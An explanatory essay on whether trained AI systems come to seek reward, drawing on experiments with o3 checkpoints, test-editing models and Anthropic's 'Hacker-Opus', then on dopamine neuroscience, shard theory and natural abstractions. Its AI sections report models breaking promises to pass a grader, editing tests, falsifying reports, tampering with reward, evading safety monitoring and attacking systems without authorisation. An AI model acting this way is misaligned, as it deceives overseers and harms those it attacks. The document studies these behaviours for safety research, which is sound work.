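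Most of the claims are about trivial programming style. For example, a Python programmer can build a list with a compact expression called a *comprehension* or with a longer *for-loop*. Neither is more correct, so the model has no other strong reason to change its choice.

If a model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions, it might start using them because it infers that users like them too. Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem, which they call *belief transfer*, in their early experiments. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional European Union law that required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, and wrote comprehensions. Its behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described, so the test could not show which one it was trying to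 please.

The solution is to give a second authority the opposite preference. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer for-loops, while another copy learns the reverse. This is like convincing one robot that its reward program rewards a full tank but the farmer wants it empty, and convincing an identical robot of the opposite. In both cases, a robot that wants reward will do what it thinks the program rewards, and one that wants to please the farmer will do what it thinks the farmer wants. A robot that pumps out of habit will do the same thing in both.

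Let *R*₁ be the share of answers with comprehensions from the copy that believes the grader prefers them, and *R*₂ the share from the other copy. The simplest measure is *R*₁ − *R*₂, which is positive if the model sides with the grader and negative if it sides with the users. This measure has little room to grow when a model nearly always uses comprehensions anyway, so the study mainly reports a *log-odds gap*:

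Δ = ln(*R*₁ / (1 − *R*₁)) − ln(*R*₂ / (1 − *R*₂))

A rise from 50% to 59% and one from 90% to 99% are both 9 points, but the log-odds gap is 0.36 for the first and 2.4 for the second. The study adjusts the rates very slightly so that 0% and 100% don't produce infinite log-odds.

### Testing the method on models with a known aim

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three models they had trained themselves before measuring models whose goals they didn't know. All three were versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. One was trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version sided with the authority it had learned to please. For example, the version trained to please the grader showed an 81-point shift towards the grader when the documents set the grader against users.

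The version trained to please users was the exception. On three other kinds of task, it slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attributed this to weak training, since the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and the new version had moved from there towards users. That explanation is plausible, but it makes a single gap harder to interpret. A gap could also arise because the documents about one authority are more convincing than those about another. Comparing two related models is safer because both learn from the same documents.

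### What the method found

The main comparison is between four *checkpoints* of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. These are copies saved at different points in a training run that was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers trained 36 further copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three features of programming style, six pairs of authorities and two ways of assigning the preferences.

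The gap in favour of the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints, averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, whether the other authority was users, OpenAI's leadership or the fictional European law. Gaps between authorities other than the grader changed much less, which is evidence against the idea that later checkpoints are simply more sensitive to anything they learn about an authority. The increase was clear on short Python tasks and one other kind of task, but small or uncertain on two more.

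Programming style matters little in itself, so the study also tested honesty. A supervisor offered the model the access it needed if it promised never to use a certain editing tool, but the model couldn't finish its task without that tool. Some copies of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and others had learned the reverse. The log-odds gaps in the table are calculated from the reported rates.

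| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise almost 90% of the time before it learned from any documents. Most of the difference therefore arose because the copies that learned that the grader rewards honesty became far more honest, even though their documents described the leadership as preferring that they finish the task. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, probably because both drew attention to honesty.

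In one transcript the researchers chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalls that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasons that the grader will run the tests and mark an unfinished task as failed, so it makes the promise and breaks it. In a second experiment, where the model could falsify regulatory reports, the gap was again large for the late checkpoint and small for the early one.

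Training a model to cheat can have a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on programming tasks where both learned to edit the tests. Højmark and colleagues then measured how far each model's use of comprehensions on short Python tasks shifted towards the grader's preference. The average shift rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so a habit of editing tests would not explain why a model also follows the grader's preference on comprehensions.

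The result for gpt-oss-120b seems to conflict with the narrow cheating that Khursheed and colleagues found in a smaller, related model, but the two studies used different training tasks. Khursheed and colleagues also measured whether cheating spreads to other tasks, while the gpt-oss-120b study measured whether a model that cheats responds more to its grader's other preferences. The small shift in Kimi K2.5 also suggests that learning to cheat does not always make a model much more reward-seeking.

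### How far the results go

Nearly all the tasks were short programming exercises. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run, and OpenAI never released those checkpoints, so the rates don't describe the o3 that people used. The method also compares only the authorities that the researchers thought to include, and a model might care more about something else, such as a written set of principles.

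A small gap is harder to interpret than a large one. The models usually answered direct questions about the implanted beliefs correctly, but often failed to recall them during more complicated tasks. On the promise task, Kimi K2.5 mentioned the preferences it had learned about error handling in only about 1% of its answers. If there is no gap in such a case, the model might lack the goal of satisfying the grader, or it might not have taken the grader into account.

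Jose and Stastny's work raises a doubt about the beliefs themselves. They used about 56,000 synthetic documents to teach a model that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour. The model defended this view under questioning and in debates. But after it learned to cheat, it became more willing to misbehave in other ways than models that had never seen the documents. The documents steered later learning predictably when they linked cheating to ethical views the model had not already connected with it, but were unreliable when they had to override an existing link.

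Preferences about programming style are new information, so they should be the easier case. The belief that "the grader rewards honesty" probably contradicts what the late o3 checkpoint learned in training, so it might have been shallow. But it reduced promise-breaking to 9%, so on that task it affected more than the model's answers to questions.

The method also needs a separate training run for each new belief. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to train a model once so that it treats any claim in a marked part of its prompt as existing knowledge. This worked nearly as well as separate training runs on some tests but fell short on others.

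### Signs of the grader inside the model

A model can act on its beliefs about a grader without writing them down, so researchers also look at its *activations*, the numbers a network computes as it works. Højmark and colleagues summarise a finding from Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the reports the company publishes with its models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor trained on activations found signs that the model was aware of a grader. These included episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

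Researchers could tell from Claude Fable 5's activations whether a training environment was easy or hard to cheat in. This distinction became stronger over training, as did the model's unwritten reasoning about graders. When the researchers altered the activations to suppress the model's representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward.

That last result shows that the representation helps produce the behaviour. But the model might use its representation of the grader to work out what an unclear task requires, just as a robot whose goal is a full tank still reads its gauge. To tell whether the model's goal is the grader's approval, researchers would have to know how it uses that representation when approval and the task conflict.

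### A model that misbehaves when it sees a grader

Anthropic created such conflicts on a larger scale. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (August 2026) describes how the company trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of its own environments that it knew were open to cheating. In simulated tests, the resulting model, "Hacker-Opus", carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. It behaved well in tests without a clear grader. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet, much as an ordinary Opus would, until Anthropic told it that it would be graded and made a grader visible.

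The researchers conclude that Hacker-Opus appears to seek reward. Its behavior clearly changes when a grader is present, which is better evidence of reward-seeking than cheating alone. But a visible grader could also trigger habits from training. One could test this by keeping the grader visible and changing what the model believes the grader rewards, as in the o3 experiments. A model acting out of habit would keep cheating even when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

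Real incidents are harder to interpret because nobody controls the conditions. After OpenAI agents broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face during a security test, the evaluation organisation METR concluded in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the test's scorer worked, not in stealing the answers.

An audit that consists mostly of ordinary conversations could miss a model like Hacker-Opus. After Anthropic's models attacked real targets in security tests, the company said its checks before release had given no warning of such severe misalignment. It has since added a security exercise with no permitted solution, to see whether a model will break the rules to finish it.

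### Why a model might serve its grader

A model that follows its grader may be a fitness-seeker, which pursues approval for its own sake, or a schemer, which pursues approval as a means to another goal. Højmark and colleagues' method does not distinguish the two, because both respond to what they believe the grader rewards.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes several kinds of fitness-seeker. A model might want a high reward for the whole episode (all the actions that share that reward), or it might care only about the later rewards that strengthen its current action. If training gives a single reward at the end of each episode, these two goals lead to the same behaviour. A model that wants future influence differs from both, because it would give up reward now to keep that influence.

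The essay also discusses what it calls an *honest test*, in which developers would truthfully offer the model full control over its own training process, inside an isolated system, and see what it does. A model that wants a high reward would have a reason to set its reward to the maximum. One that wants future influence would have a reason to leave the reward alone, since the developers might otherwise decide not to use it. A model with the goal its developers intended would also leave the reward alone, so the test would be informative only if the model set its reward to the maximum.

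The test also depends on the model believing the offer. It might suspect that the developers will interrupt as soon as it touches the reward and then train it not to do so again. Such training might teach it only to distrust the next offer.

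## How brains trained by reward come to value other things

Redwood Research's honest test would offer a model full control over its own reward. Most people would probably decline such an offer. Their brains learn partly from reward signals, and the chemical dopamine carries much of this signalling, yet people say they care about their children and not about dopamine. They are a natural example of how training on a signal can produce a goal about something else, which makes it more plausible that, as Turner claims, a trained system need not want reward. The example would be much weaker if people resisted the signal only because they can rarely access it.

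### What the signal does

Neuroscientists sometimes use "reward" for a piece of cheese and sometimes for the brain's response to it. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Social drives 1*, uses the word only for the response. When a hungry mouse eats cheese, the reward is the resulting signals in its brain, not the cheese.

Brains learn most from rewards they didn't expect. The *reward prediction error* is the reward an animal receives minus the reward it expected. Suppose a light comes on shortly before a monkey gets juice with a reward value of 1, and after each trial the monkey's expectation moves halfway towards the reward it received.

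| Trial | Expected | Received | Prediction error | New expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Third | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| After long training | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Juice withheld | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |

*Temporal difference learning*, a version of this theory that researchers also use to train machines, counts good news as well as juice. Its prediction error is

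δ = *r* + γ*V*(next) − *V*(now)

where *V* is the expected future reward and γ gives later rewards slightly less weight. If γ is close to 1, a light that comes on without warning gives a trained monkey an error of about 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. The juice that follows gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0.

Schultz, Dayan and Montague showed in 1997 that many dopamine neurons follow this pattern. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, report that 55 to 80% of the neurons recorded in those macaque experiments fired more after an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted one, fired less when an expected reward failed to arrive, and did not change their firing when a reward came as expected. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* reports that the response also grows with the size of the error. However, a neuron's firing rate can't fall below zero, which compresses the response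 to bad surprises.

The signal also changes what animals learn. If a rat already expects food after a light, it learns little about a tone added to the light, because the food produces no error. When Steinberg and colleagues artificially stimulated rats' dopamine neurons in an experiment of this kind, the rats learned about the added cue even though the food was the same as before. They learned from the signal, just as the farmer's robot learns from the reward program and not from the water.

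Dopamine does not always behave as the theory predicts. Dudhabhate and Costa describe dopamine neurons whose activity is quite different from the prediction, and dopamine release that keeps rising as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* defends a rival theory in which animals work backwards from a reward to whatever came before it. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* explains that, on this theory, dopamine conveys that one thing caused another rather than that a prediction was wrong. In both theories the signal teaches the animal about other things, and neither theory requires the animal to have a concept of the signal.

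### Wanting, liking and habit

Many researchers used to think dopamine produced pleasure. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes the experiments that changed their minds. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human infants do. Rats that had lost 98 to 99% of the dopamine in two regions of the brain never ate, drank or pursued any other reward voluntarily. But they licked their lips as usual when researchers put a sweet solution into their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system in other rats made them pursue food more without making them like it more.

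Robinson and Berridge call dopamine's contribution "wanting", in quotation marks because it can occur without conscious desire. In one study, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless and that they were sampling them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. Pleasure, or "liking", depends on a smaller and more fragile network. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* suggests this may be why intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires. Schroeder's three faces of desire (being moved, being pleased and learning) can therefore occur separately in a brain.

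"Wanting" can also attach to a cue. When a cue regularly comes before food, some rats go to where the food will arrive, while others approach the cue itself. Drug users sometimes pick up pebbles that look like lumps of the drug. In these cases, the animal or person pursues something that usually goes with the reward, even when that thing is useless.

A different kind of experiment tests whether an animal acts for the sake of a result at all. Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind for free. They then made each rat ill after it ate one of the two kinds, and put the rats back with the lever but no pellets. Rats that had become averse to the lever's pellets pressed less than rats that had become averse to the free ones. Because pressing no longer brought any pellets, the rats couldn't have learned afresh that it brought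 something nasty. They must have combined what they knew about the lever with what the pellets were now worth to them. This is called *goal-directed* action, and it can disappear with practice. In a follow-up by Adams, rats that had earned 100 pellets also pressed less once they were averse to them, but rats that had earned 500 went on pressing, which he took as a sign of *habit*.

The belief-changing experiments on o3 similarly change what a model believes and check whether its behaviour follows. But behaviour that persists after such a change is weak evidence of habit. Robinson and Berridge point out that intense "wanting" could also keep an animal pressing for something it no longer values. Long training also doesn't reliably produce habits in people. De Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts in 2018. Even when behaviour clearly does follow the change, the result doesn't show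 what the agent's goal refers to. Illness makes a pellet both less attractive as food and less pleasant to eat, so a rat that wants the pellet and a rat that wants the pleasure will both stop.

### What happens when the signal is within reach

In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and gave the rats a lever that sent a current through them. One rat pressed the lever more than 7,500 times in 12 hours, and nearly stopped when the experimenters switched the current off. Hibbard calls Ring and Orseau's reward-maximiser, with its delusion box, a precise analogy to these rats. Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) gave hungry rats a short period each day to press for either food or stimulation, and some with electrodes in the hypothalamus chose stimulation over food until they starved.

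There are only a few human cases. Robert Heath, a psychiatrist in New Orleans, implanted electrodes in patients in experiments that many later critics considered unethical. One man pressed the button that stimulated his brain up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when the researchers took it away. Another, who had epilepsy, had several buttons that stimulated different parts of his brain. The one he pressed most made him irritable and was not the one that gave him the most pleasure. He said it almost brought back a memory, and he kept pressing to get the memory into focus. An observer who only counted presses would have concluded that he wanted the stimulation itself.

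In 1986, Portenoy and colleagues described a woman who had an electrode in her thalamus to treat chronic pain. She stimulated herself for most of the day, neglected her family, developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial, and tampered with the device to get more current. At times she begged her family to limit her access, then demanded the device back. Of these patients, she most resembles the robot that jams its gauge, though unlike the robot she sometimes wanted to be stopped. The patients were very few and all ill, so their cases show that direct stimulation can take over a person's behaviour, but not how often this would happen.

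Drugs provide far more evidence. Dudhabhate and Costa mention a proposal that addictive drugs produce prediction errors without limit. Suppose a drug always produces an error of at least 0.3, however much of its effect the brain already expects. With the learning rate in the table, the expected value would rise by at least 0.15 with every dose and never settle. A rat should then always be able to learn about a new cue for cocaine, even when another cue already predicts the drug. Panlilio and colleagues tested this in 2007 and found that an existing cue blocked learning about a new one, as it does with food, so the proposal is too simple, at least for cocaine.

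Robinson and Berridge's own theory is that repeated use makes the dopamine system of some people more reactive to the drug and its cues. These people come to "want" the drug more even if they like it less, and this can last for years after they stop. Not everyone is equally susceptible. Robinson and Berridge report that 25 to 40% of people who try heroin become addicted, while under 4% of patients whose doctors prescribe opioids for pain develop problematic use. Many people who misuse drugs when young stop on their own in their thirties or forties.

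In addiction, too, the dopamine signal makes people come to strongly want something outside the brain, in this case a drug, which is not quite the same as adopting dopamine itself as a goal. People with addictions are very resourceful in finding money and sellers. They also often wish they didn't want the drug, and their other goals often survive alongside the craving.

### Rats that turn down cocaine

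In most early drug experiments, the rat had nothing to do except take the drug. Lenoir and colleagues (2007), in *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, let rats choose repeatedly between a lever that delivered cocaine into a vein and one that gave them 20 seconds of access to water sweetened with saccharin. Most of the rats (94%) preferred the sweet water. Neither higher doses of cocaine nor a history of escalating use reversed the preference. In a later analysis from the same laboratory, fewer than 15% of the rats with the heaviest past use kept choosing cocaine when they were hungry and the alternative was sugar.

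Venniro and colleagues (2018), in *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models*, replaced the sweet water with social contact. One lever delivered methamphetamine or heroin, and the other opened a door to another rat for a minute. The rats strongly preferred social contact, regardless of their sex, the drug dose, or their score on a scale of addiction-like behaviour. They chose it less often when the researchers delayed it or paired it with a shock.

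The effect of delay suggests that part of the preference may reflect timing. Sweetness is immediate, while a drug takes time to act and its effects linger into the next choice. The results also vary between drugs. Lenoir's group found in 2013 that rats with long daily access to heroin came to choose it over sweet water more often. A rat choosing between two levers also has an easier alternative to drugs than many people do.

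These studies are good evidence against the idea that any animal with direct access to a drug will give up everything else for it. They are much weaker evidence that the rats value something other than reward, because sweetness and company also produce reward signals. Saccharin has no calories, so a rat that chooses it is pursuing a taste that normally indicates sugar. Lenoir and colleagues took their result as a warning about how powerful sweetness is. The experiment with company is more convincing because there really is another rat behind the door, but it doesn't test whether the rat making the choice would settle for a perfect imitation.

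### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner propose an explanation for how desires come to be about friends rather than reward. CHAI, the research centre where Turner then worked, summarises it in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). The summary describes human values as many separate influences on decisions, or *shards*, each active in certain contexts. Suppose a woman tells a joke and her friend smiles. Her brain's reward circuits respond, and learning strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as "tell a joke" or "go and see my friend". After this happens many times, she has a friendship shard that makes her more likely to act on such thoughts.

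Those thoughts use concepts already in her world-model. "My friend" is one of them, and "dopamine" usually isn't. As her model improves, the same shard can favour plans she has never tried, such as moving to a town where the friend lives. She can later learn how dopamine works without coming to want it, because learning this fact doesn't create a new shard.

The account is less clear about which concept reward strengthens. When the friend smiles, the woman also represents the friend's face, a warm feeling and perhaps the thought of being liked. Reward could strengthen any of these, and each would make her visit the friend. Pope and Turner can say that varied experience weeds out the accidental ones, but experience rarely separates the friend from the friend's face.

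How well the theory fits human learning is also in doubt. ErisApprentice's critique *Shard Theory* (2024) reviews psychology and neuroscience. It finds that the theory's emphasis on context resembles conditioning, but that the theory neglects top-down influences, which may make human values depend less on context. For example, someone who accepts the principle that all suffering matters may start to care about animals they have never met.

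Another difficulty is explaining why a shard would last. If reward built the friendship shard, the shard should weaken over years when the friend is far away and thinking about them brings no reward. Byrnes takes this problem seriously because he holds that desires persist only if they keep predicting reward.

### Learned desires under innate guidance

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) divides the brain into two systems. The *Learning Subsystem*, which includes the cortex, starts with almost no knowledge and builds a world-model from experience. The *Steering Subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified circuits that supply rewards such as pain for injury and pleasure for eating when hungry.

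*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) describes two learning processes that run side by side. One updates beliefs from sensory input, and the other updates desires from reward. How good a plan seems to someone depends on their current desires. A prediction that the plan will bring a lot of reward is only a belief about its consequences.

Suppose a father currently values an evening with his children at 10 and taking a drug at −20. He values the drug negatively because he associates it with neglecting them, although he believes it would produce a reward of 100. He goes home because he ranks his options by present valuation, whereas ranking them by predicted reward would lead him to take the drug. But if he tries the drug once and his valuation moves halfway towards the reward, it becomes −20 + 0.5 × 120 = 40, and the next evening he prefers the drug. Addiction takes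 hold less easily in real brains, as the figures for heroin show. The example explains why Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes, since trying them would change the desires that now protect him.

This still leaves the problem of the absent friend. Innate circuits can't look up "my friend is unhappy" in the world-model, because the cortex learns its concepts from scratch and the genes can't specify in advance which neurons will represent what. Byrnes explains his solution with spiders. A circuit in the brainstem can detect something that looks like a skittering spider and make the person jumpy, but it can't detect a spider behind the sofa. If reward depended only on what a person sees, people would learn to deal with spiders by closing their eyes.

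Byrnes therefore proposes a learned *predictor* that sits between the world-model and the reward. While the person attends to what they see, the predictor learns which thoughts go with the brainstem's alarm. Later it can set off the same alarm when the person merely thinks there is a spider nearby. It stops learning at those times, so not seeing a spider doesn't teach it that unseen spiders are harmless.

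He thinks that compassion works in much the same way:

1. Innate detectors respond to faces, voices and touch, and switch on a signal that means roughly "thinking of a person".
2. For a fraction of a second, the brain pays less attention to its own body, so any feeling it represents is probably the other person's.
3. A predictor trained on the person's own pleasure and displeasure reads that feeling.
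4. If the other person counts as a friend, their apparent pleasure produces positive reward and their apparent suffering produces negative reward. For an enemy, the signs are reversed.

The predictors learn when people are physically present but continue to respond to thoughts of absent people. A mother therefore gets a real negative reward when she thinks of her son being unhappy in another country, which keeps her concern for him from fading. Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being who offers to buy his spouse a bubble tea if he presses a button that kills billions of peaceful aliens he will never meet. He would refuse even though nobody would ever know.

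Byrnes is very confident about the two subsystems, the innate detectors and the predictors, but calls the circuits for particular social instincts speculative and oversimplified. He names likely brain regions for many of the parts but often says that he doesn't know exactly where they are. The animal evidence is suggestive at best. Rats will free a trapped companion they are friendly with, but he points out that they might simply find a happy squeak rewarding.

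### Where human caring goes wrong

On this account, sympathy depends on how well someone *seems* to be doing, so a person can get rid of the negative reward either by helping or by looking away. *Social drives 1* lists several ways to look away, including thinking about something else, deciding that the sufferer is an enemy or unimportant, and persuading oneself that they are fine. All of these reduce the negative reward without reducing the suffering. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever resist doing this. He suggests that they resist partly because they enjoy imagining themselves as compassionate, since others would admire it, and partly because anxiety forces their attention back to the problem.

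Sympathy can also attach to the wrong thing even when it works as designed. It rewards the thought that others feel good, so on its own it would favour putting unhappy people into Nozick's experience machine against their will. Byrnes thinks a second drive, for the approval of people one likes and admires, usually prevents this by making people respect others' wishes and take pride in following norms.

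*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) considers building such drives into a future AI whose learning resembles the brain's, and explores several ways this could fail. The AI might extend its sympathy to teddy bears, or withhold it from people. An AI that wanted approval might brainwash people into admiring it. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught, but a sufficiently powerful AI might find the idea of being caught absurd. He also notes, on the other side, that people can care how they would look to a cartoon character, whom they can't brainwash. He is unsure whether human decency needs some real chance of getting caught.

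A more general problem is that the longer an AI learns desires from reward, the better those desires fit the reward, including its mistakes. An AI whose reward includes human feedback may eventually learn to want that feedback even when getting it requires kidnapping people's families. Designers could stop updating the desires, but the AI would then have to apply old desires to situations and concepts they never covered, as in de Blanc's ontological crises. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* offers no solution. Humans seem to manage partly because their brains pause some updates and not others.

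### How much carries over to AI

Children form attachments years before they hear of dopamine, so reward can strengthen their thoughts about parents and friends when they have no thoughts about reward to strengthen. A large language model learns in nearly the reverse order. It reads about reward, graders and cheating before reinforcement learning starts, as Turner has since acknowledged. It also reads about tasks, people and kindness, so training can strengthen those concepts, but it could strengthen thoughts about reward instead.

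People also have poor access to their own reward. They can't edit it by thinking, and the nearest substitutes are drugs, which are costly and dangerous, and surgery. Cases of the few people with electrodes implanted in their brains suggest that some people would become addicted if access were easier. How much access a model has depends on its developers. Some models can already edit the tests that determine their reward, and Hacker-Opus tampered with its reward in simulations. Once developers stop training a model, though, its reward no longer changes it, so it keeps whatever it learned. In Byrnes's account, a human desire soon disappears when it stops predicting reward.

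If Byrnes is right, innate social drives are much of what keeps human concern directed at other people. The usual rewards for language models include nothing comparable. A grader scores an answer or a finished task, and harm that goes undetected doesn't lower the score. Byrnes calls such rewards *behaviorist* because they depend only on what the system does and what happens in the world, not on what it is thinking. Models learn a great deal about compassion from human writing and may imitate it. That gives them an initial disposition, but no continuing reward maintains it when training favours something else.

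Evolution shaped the human reward system itself. Parents whose rewards led them to neglect their babies left fewer descendants, so the drives that survived tend to produce adults who look after children, at least in the conditions our ancestors lived in. Developers also select, by changing rewards and discarding models that behave badly. But an AI's failure affects the next model only if it shows up in somebody's tests, whereas a baby's survival affected the next generation whether or not anyone measured it.

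## Natural abstractions as shared reference points

Genes can't point to "my friend" in a brain's world-model, because the brain learns its concepts from scratch. Designers who want to give an AI a goal about trees have a similar problem, since they don't know in advance which concepts the AI will form or where in the network to find them. The problem would be much easier if any capable learner in our world formed many of the same concepts that people do. John Wentworth calls this idea the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. If he is right, an AI that has learned enough about forests will have a concept that corresponds to "tree", and designers could use it to define a goal.

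An *abstraction* here is a summary of a thing that leaves out most of its details and keeps what helps predict other things. A mouse running from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but not the position of each hair, because no single hair affects the mouse in a way the mouse could predict.

### Three claims

The *natural abstraction* page on the forum LessWrong quotes Wentworth's 2021 version of the hypothesis, which covers the first two claims below and the link to human concepts. A plan to tie an AI's goals to human values also needs the third claim.

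- **Good summaries exist.** Engineers can describe a computer chip by its voltages and ignore the individual electrons, and for most purposes they can ignore the exact voltages too and describe the chip as a logical circuit.
- **Varied minds find them.** People, animals, AI systems and perhaps aliens would arrive at roughly the same summaries, including many of the concepts that people use every day.
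- **Human values are built from them.** What people care about can be stated in terms of these shared concepts.

Hardly anyone disputes the first claim. The second has to be tested by experiment. The third has a strong form, in which any capable AI would form the concept "what people value", and a weaker form, in which an AI would have only the concepts that make it up, such as "person", "pain" and "promise". If only the weaker form is true, someone still has to specify how those concepts combine.

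### Mediation and redundancy

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) specifies exactly which summaries one mind can count on finding in another. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be two parts of the world, such as two regions of a gas. A latent variable Λ is a *natural latent* over them if it meets two conditions.

The first is *mediation*. For anyone who knows Λ, one part contains no further information about the other:

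P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) × P(*X*₂ | Λ)

The second is *redundancy*. Either part is enough to work out Λ, so there are functions *f*₁ and *f*₂ with

Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂)

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes very close to meeting both conditions. Measuring it in either region gives the same result, and once the temperature is known, the motion of the molecules in one region provides no further information about their motion in the other.

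An earlier essay with the same title, *Natural Latents* (2024), gives an example where both conditions hold exactly. Alice draws random green and purple lines. She sends Bob a copy with only the green ones, and he adds random purple lines of his own. The green lines are a natural latent over the two pictures. Anyone can identify them from either picture, and they are the only information Alice's picture gives about Bob's.

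### A thousand flips of a coin

Most interesting cases meet the conditions only approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and treats the first 500 flips as *X*₁ and the last 500 as *X*₂. If the coin comes up heads with probability *b*, the share of heads in each half has a standard deviation of

√(*b*(1 − *b*)/500) ≤ √(0.25/500) ≈ 0.022

Either half therefore gives the bias to within about 0.022, so redundancy holds approximately. Mediation holds exactly, because the flips are independent given *b*. Someone who doesn't know *b* but sees 350 heads in the first half has good reason to expect about 350 in the second.

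Other summaries of the flips meet only one of the conditions.

| Variable | Makes the halves independent | Recoverable from either half |
|---|---|---|
| The coin's bias | Yes | Yes, to within about 0.022 |
| Whether heads or tails is more common | No | Usually |
| A full list of the first 500 flips | Yes | No, only from the first half |

The second variable fails mediation because it leaves out too much. Someone who knows only that heads is more common can still learn from the first half whether to expect 260 or 450 heads in the second.

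The size of the parts also matters. A single flip reveals almost nothing about the bias, so redundancy would fail badly if each flip counted as a separate part. Wentworth and Lorell divide 1,000 die rolls into two halves because the error in their results grows with the number of parts.

### When translation is guaranteed

The main theorem rests on a simpler result. If Λ meets the mediation condition, and either part alone determines a variable Λ′, then Λ also determines Λ′. Once Λ is fixed, *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are independent, because the two parts are, but they are also always equal, because both are Λ′. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so each value of Λ goes with a single value of Λ′.

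Now suppose Alice and Bob each have a model of the same world. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- They divide what they observe into the same two parts, and they give the same probabilities to everything that might happen in those parts.
- Each has a latent variable that makes the two parts independent.

Beyond that, Bob's variable can be anything. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's variable is certain to be a function of Bob's if, and only if, hers also meets the redundancy condition. The "if" follows from the simpler result. For the "only if", suppose Bob's variable is a complete record of *X*₁. This makes the parts independent, since nothing is left to learn about *X*₁, so Alice's variable must be recoverable from *X*₁ alone. Bob could have recorded *X*₂ instead, so her variable must also be recoverable from *X*₂ alone. In the coin example, Bob could memorise the first 500 flips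 and have no concept of bias, and Alice could still get the bias from his list by counting the heads.

The farmer is in Alice's position. The water is the same height on both sides of the tank, and someone who knows that height can't learn anything about the ripples on one side from the ripples on the other. If the robot makes the same predictions about both sides as the farmer, and some variable in its model explains why the two sides agree, then that variable determines the water level.

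The result survives small errors. Wentworth and Lorell measure them in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. Let ε_med be the amount by which mediation fails, and let ε_red be how uncertain someone who sees only one part would be about Λ′. Anyone who knows Λ is then uncertain about Λ′ by at most

ε_med + 2ε_red

Their worked example has two batches of 1,000 coin flips, with every bias equally likely at the start. Λ is the bias, and Λ′ is whether heads or tails was more common in the first batch. Someone who saw only the second batch would have an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Λ′, nearly all of it from coins with a bias close to one half. Mediation is exact, so knowing the bias leaves at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, of uncertainty about Λ′.

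### What the theorem leaves out

A function from Bob's variable to Alice's may exist even if nobody can compute it. Bob might hold her variable in encrypted form, which contains the same information but is useless without the key. Critics of Wentworth's programme raised this problem in 2023, and he agreed that his results had ignored how minds encode their concepts. The 2025 theorem is also about information alone, so it doesn't show designers where in a network to look for the water level, or how hard it would be to read.

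The critics also objected that what counts as redundant depends on how one divides up the world. If two particles are always on the same side of a line, the position of either one determines which side they are on. But physicists also describe such a pair by its midpoint and the distance between the particles, and then only the midpoint determines the side. Wentworth answers that causes act locally, which favours dividing the world into regions of space. That seems reasonable for tanks and trees, but it is less clear how to divide up a friendship or a contract.

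The assumption of equal predictions causes more trouble, because people usually want an AI's help when it can predict things they can't. A machine that could foresee each flip from the movement of the thumb would give different probabilities from Alice's, and knowing the coin's bias would add little to its predictions. In the pointers problem, the helper likewise has a better model than the person. The mediation condition can at least help identify human concepts that a better model may lack. If poor sleep still makes low mood more likely among people who are equally depressed, then "depression" doesn't make the symptoms independent, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that a better model will contain that concept.

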